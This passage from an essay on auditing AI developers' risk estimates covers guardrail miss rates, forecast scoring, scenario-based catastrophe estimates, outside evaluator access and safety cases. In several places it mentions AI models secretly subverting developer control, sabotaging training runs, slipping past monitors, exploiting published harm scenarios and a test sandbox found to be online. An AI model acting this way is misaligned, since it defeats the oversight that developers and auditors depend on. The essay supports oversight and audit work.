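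The auditor knows even less about how well the guardrail works, because the same log could come from a good guardrail or a useless one. If all 40 blocked actions were harmful, the guardrail made no false blocks and missed only 2 of 42 harmful actions, a miss rate of 4.8%, but if all 40 were harmless, it missed the only 2 harmful actions, a miss rate of 100%.

The range grows with the share of missing outcomes. In May 2024 polling that Dominitz and Manski use as an example, fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted responded, and 54.4% of those who did supported Donald Trump. Without any assumption about the people who did not respond, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. When a developer withholds a model altogether, the only outcome is missing, and the range is 0% to 100%.

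### Narrowing the range

Researchers often fill such gaps by assuming that outcomes are missing at random, which here means that blocked actions are harmful at the same rate as allowed ones. The harm rate would then be 0.21%. This is a poor assumption for a guardrail, because a guardrail is meant to block suspicious actions. Some statisticians argue that the assumption becomes more credible when researchers compare cases that match on more characteristics. Dominitz and Manski see no general basis for this. A blocked deletion may have been more dangerous than an allowed one even if the two match on everything in the log.

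A weaker assumption is that blocked actions are harmful at least as often as allowed ones, but at most 30 percentage points more often. The harm rate is then between 0.2% and 1.4%, but the auditor has to defend the 30-point limit. Dominitz and Manski cite a "Law of Decreasing Credibility", under which stronger assumptions lead to stronger but less credible conclusions.

It is better to learn something about the blocked actions themselves. Experts can review them, and engineers can replay them in a sandbox that copies the original environment. Here is what invented results might do to the two ranges:

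| Evidence about the 40 blocked actions | Harm rate without the guardrail | Guardrail's miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% to 4.2% | 4.8% to 100% |
| Experts judge 10 harmful and 22 harmless, and disagree about 8 | 1.2% to 2.0% | 10% to 17% |
| Replay shows that 3 of those 8 are harmful and 4 harmless | 1.5% to 1.6% | 12.5% to 13.3% |

The reliability of these ranges depends on the quality of the evidence. Experts who know that the guardrail blocked an action may defer to it, so the auditor should hide the guardrail's verdict and mix in some allowed actions. Reviewing allowed actions would also help find unnoticed harms among the 960. A replay may miss harm that depends on how people outside the sandbox respond, and Anthropic's cybersecurity tests showed that a supposedly sealed environment may be connected to the internet.

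When actions are easy to undo, a developer can also let through a random one in twenty of those the guardrail would have blocked. Chance alone then decides which outcomes go unseen, which justifies the missing-at-random assumption. Nobody should do this with actions that might cause irreversible harm.

Agents react to being blocked, so even perfect knowledge of the 40 blocked actions would not show what the agent would have done without the guardrail. Ray therefore asks developers to run the same tasks with and without the guardrail and compare the results.

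### Scoring forecasts

If a forecaster makes many predictions, an auditor can check the probabilities against what happened. A standard measure is the Brier score, the average of

(forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe.

The score is a very weak test of a forecast about a single rare disaster. If no disaster happens, a forecast of 3% scores 0.0009, a forecast of 4% scores 0.0016, and a forecast of zero gets a perfect score. The incentive to be honest is also tiny, because a forecaster who believes 4% but reports 3% worsens the expected score by only 0.01², or 0.0001. An auditor would need outcomes for about 1,900 comparable models before the evidence favored 4% over 3% by 20 to 1, by the same calculation that gave 210 models for telling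 3.1% from 1%.

Restraint makes forecasts even harder to check because it prevents some of the outcomes they would be checked against. If a developer puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 70% and withholds it, nobody ever scores that forecast. A developer that is consistently too pessimistic may therefore never find out.

Scoring is more useful for events that happen often and soon. A developer can forecast how many serious incidents a model will cause in its first month, or whether outside testers will get past its safeguards within 30 days. A poor record on such questions is a good reason to distrust the developer's other estimates, but a good one is weaker evidence that its estimates of catastrophe are right, because catastrophes may arise in ways that everyday failures do not.

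### Documenting estimates that nobody can test

An auditor who cannot compare an estimate with outcomes can still examine how people produced it. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure based partly on terrorism insurance. The US government's terrorism insurance program has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive material over Atlanta. The request specified the street corner, time of day and wind direction.

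In the proposed procedure, one team writes an equally specific story about an AI catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, people who estimate risks for insurers, judges how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do. The organizer combines their figures with estimates for events that have already occurred, publishes the story and the numbers, and begins again with a new story. The expected yearly loss is

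Σ λₖ · ξₖ, summed over all kinds of event k,

where λₖ is how often an event of that kind happens per year and ξₖ is the average loss it causes. If an imagined catastrophe has a frequency of 1% a year and would cause a loss of 1000 units, it adds 10 units to the total. An analyst who does not use the procedure, and has only a 30% chance of thinking of that catastrophe, leaves out 7 of those units on average.

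Carpenter and colleagues separate the writers from the underwriters so that the underwriters can treat a frightening story with skepticism and give it a very low probability. The separation also makes the inputs harder to manipulate. Each story stays on file with the underwriters' estimate, so a developer cannot quietly drop a scenario it considers far-fetched.

The procedure does not make the estimates accurate. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that without an actual catastrophe there is "no reality check". Their model assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero, so they make the total less precise without biasing it. If the underwriters share a blind spot, their errors will not cancel, however many stories they read. The writers may also prefer dramatic scenarios or ones that resemble past events, so Carpenter and colleagues suggest using varied teams and auditing how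 the teams choose their stories.

Publishing the stories also has risks, because criminals could learn from them and a misaligned AI might favor harmful actions that people had not yet described. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some stories private, although this would prevent most outsiders from checking them.

### What outside evaluators can inspect

Most of these records are confidential, so an audit depends on what the company lets the auditor see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance, ranging from level 1, where auditors rely heavily on information from the company, to level 4, where they can rule out that the company has deceived them about anything important. The paper places the best current practice at level 1, recommends level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and describes levels 3 and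 4 as not yet feasible.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine model internals, training processes and the allocation of computing power, read governance records, and interview staff. The records and interviews matter most for auditing a restraint, because they can show which options the company considered and whether anyone changed an estimate shortly before the decision.

Companies began to allow more outside scrutiny in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. METR had already reviewed several of the Risk Reports in which Anthropic weighs benefits against risks. Such reviews come close to auditing the decision itself.

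OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee level" access, but the company's pilot program appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four evaluators. Apollo Research is studying whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce is spending six weeks reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire is analyzing models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. These projects can reveal whether some of the inputs to OpenAI's decisions are sound, but they focus on models and tests rather than on how the company decides to release or pause.

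Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms of Apollo's work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. A similar restriction on publishing what employees say would seriously hinder an audit of a release decision, because the real reasons for the decision may have been stated only in conversation.

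Apollo and OpenAI soon disagreed about the scope of the work. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, accused OpenAI of limiting the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. According to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026), the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

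The formula for missing outcomes shows why an audit's scope matters. Suppose a company chooses a tenth of its training runs for an evaluator to inspect, and the evaluator finds no sign of sabotage by a model. The share of all runs that contain sabotage could still be anywhere from 0% to 90%. If the evaluator picks the runs at random instead, a clean result is much stronger evidence about the rest.

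Evaluators also need to see models early. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version, shortly before release, miss harm a model does while only the company's staff are using it. They also miss weaknesses in the company's procedures, such as monitors that do not cover every use of a model.

More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which lists conditions that would make such evaluations credible. They want evaluators to keep full editorial control, disclose what access they had, and refuse any payment that depends on their findings. They also want companies to use several evaluators and let them report where they disagree. This would especially help with auditing probabilities, because a developer's estimate of 3% is harder to defend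 if three evaluators independently arrive at 10%.

### What safety cases add

Access gives an auditor evidence, and a safety case is a structured argument that shows what the evidence is supposed to prove. The developer states a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. An auditor can then challenge a specific step instead of arguing about a general impression of safety.

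OpenAI says the outside assessments complement its own safety cases, and Apollo's part of the work has a similar structure. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess: training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, strong tests do not bring out such behavior, models have not attempted it during internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

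Dividing the argument this way also shows how doubts add up. Suppose a safety case needs all four claims to be true, and each has a 5% chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is 5% if they are always false together, about 19% if they are independent, and 20% if no two are ever false at once. If a claim is false, the argument no longer shows that the model is safe, although the model may still be safe. So a developer with four well-supported claims may be unable to show that the chance of danger is below 3.1%.

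A safety case can also include the conditions under which it stops being valid. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems. They want a conclusion to lapse automatically when one of its main assumptions no longer holds. If Anthropic's cybersecurity tests had rested on a safety case that included the explicit claim that the machines were offline, someone would have had to supply evidence for that claim and might have found the open connection.

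Developers write safety cases to justify going ahead, so they do little to expose unnecessary restraint. A developer that holds back a model could write a matching case for restraint, setting out the benefits it is giving up, the harm it expects to prevent and the evidence that would end the hold. An auditor could later check whether that evidence had arrived and whether the developer had acted on it.
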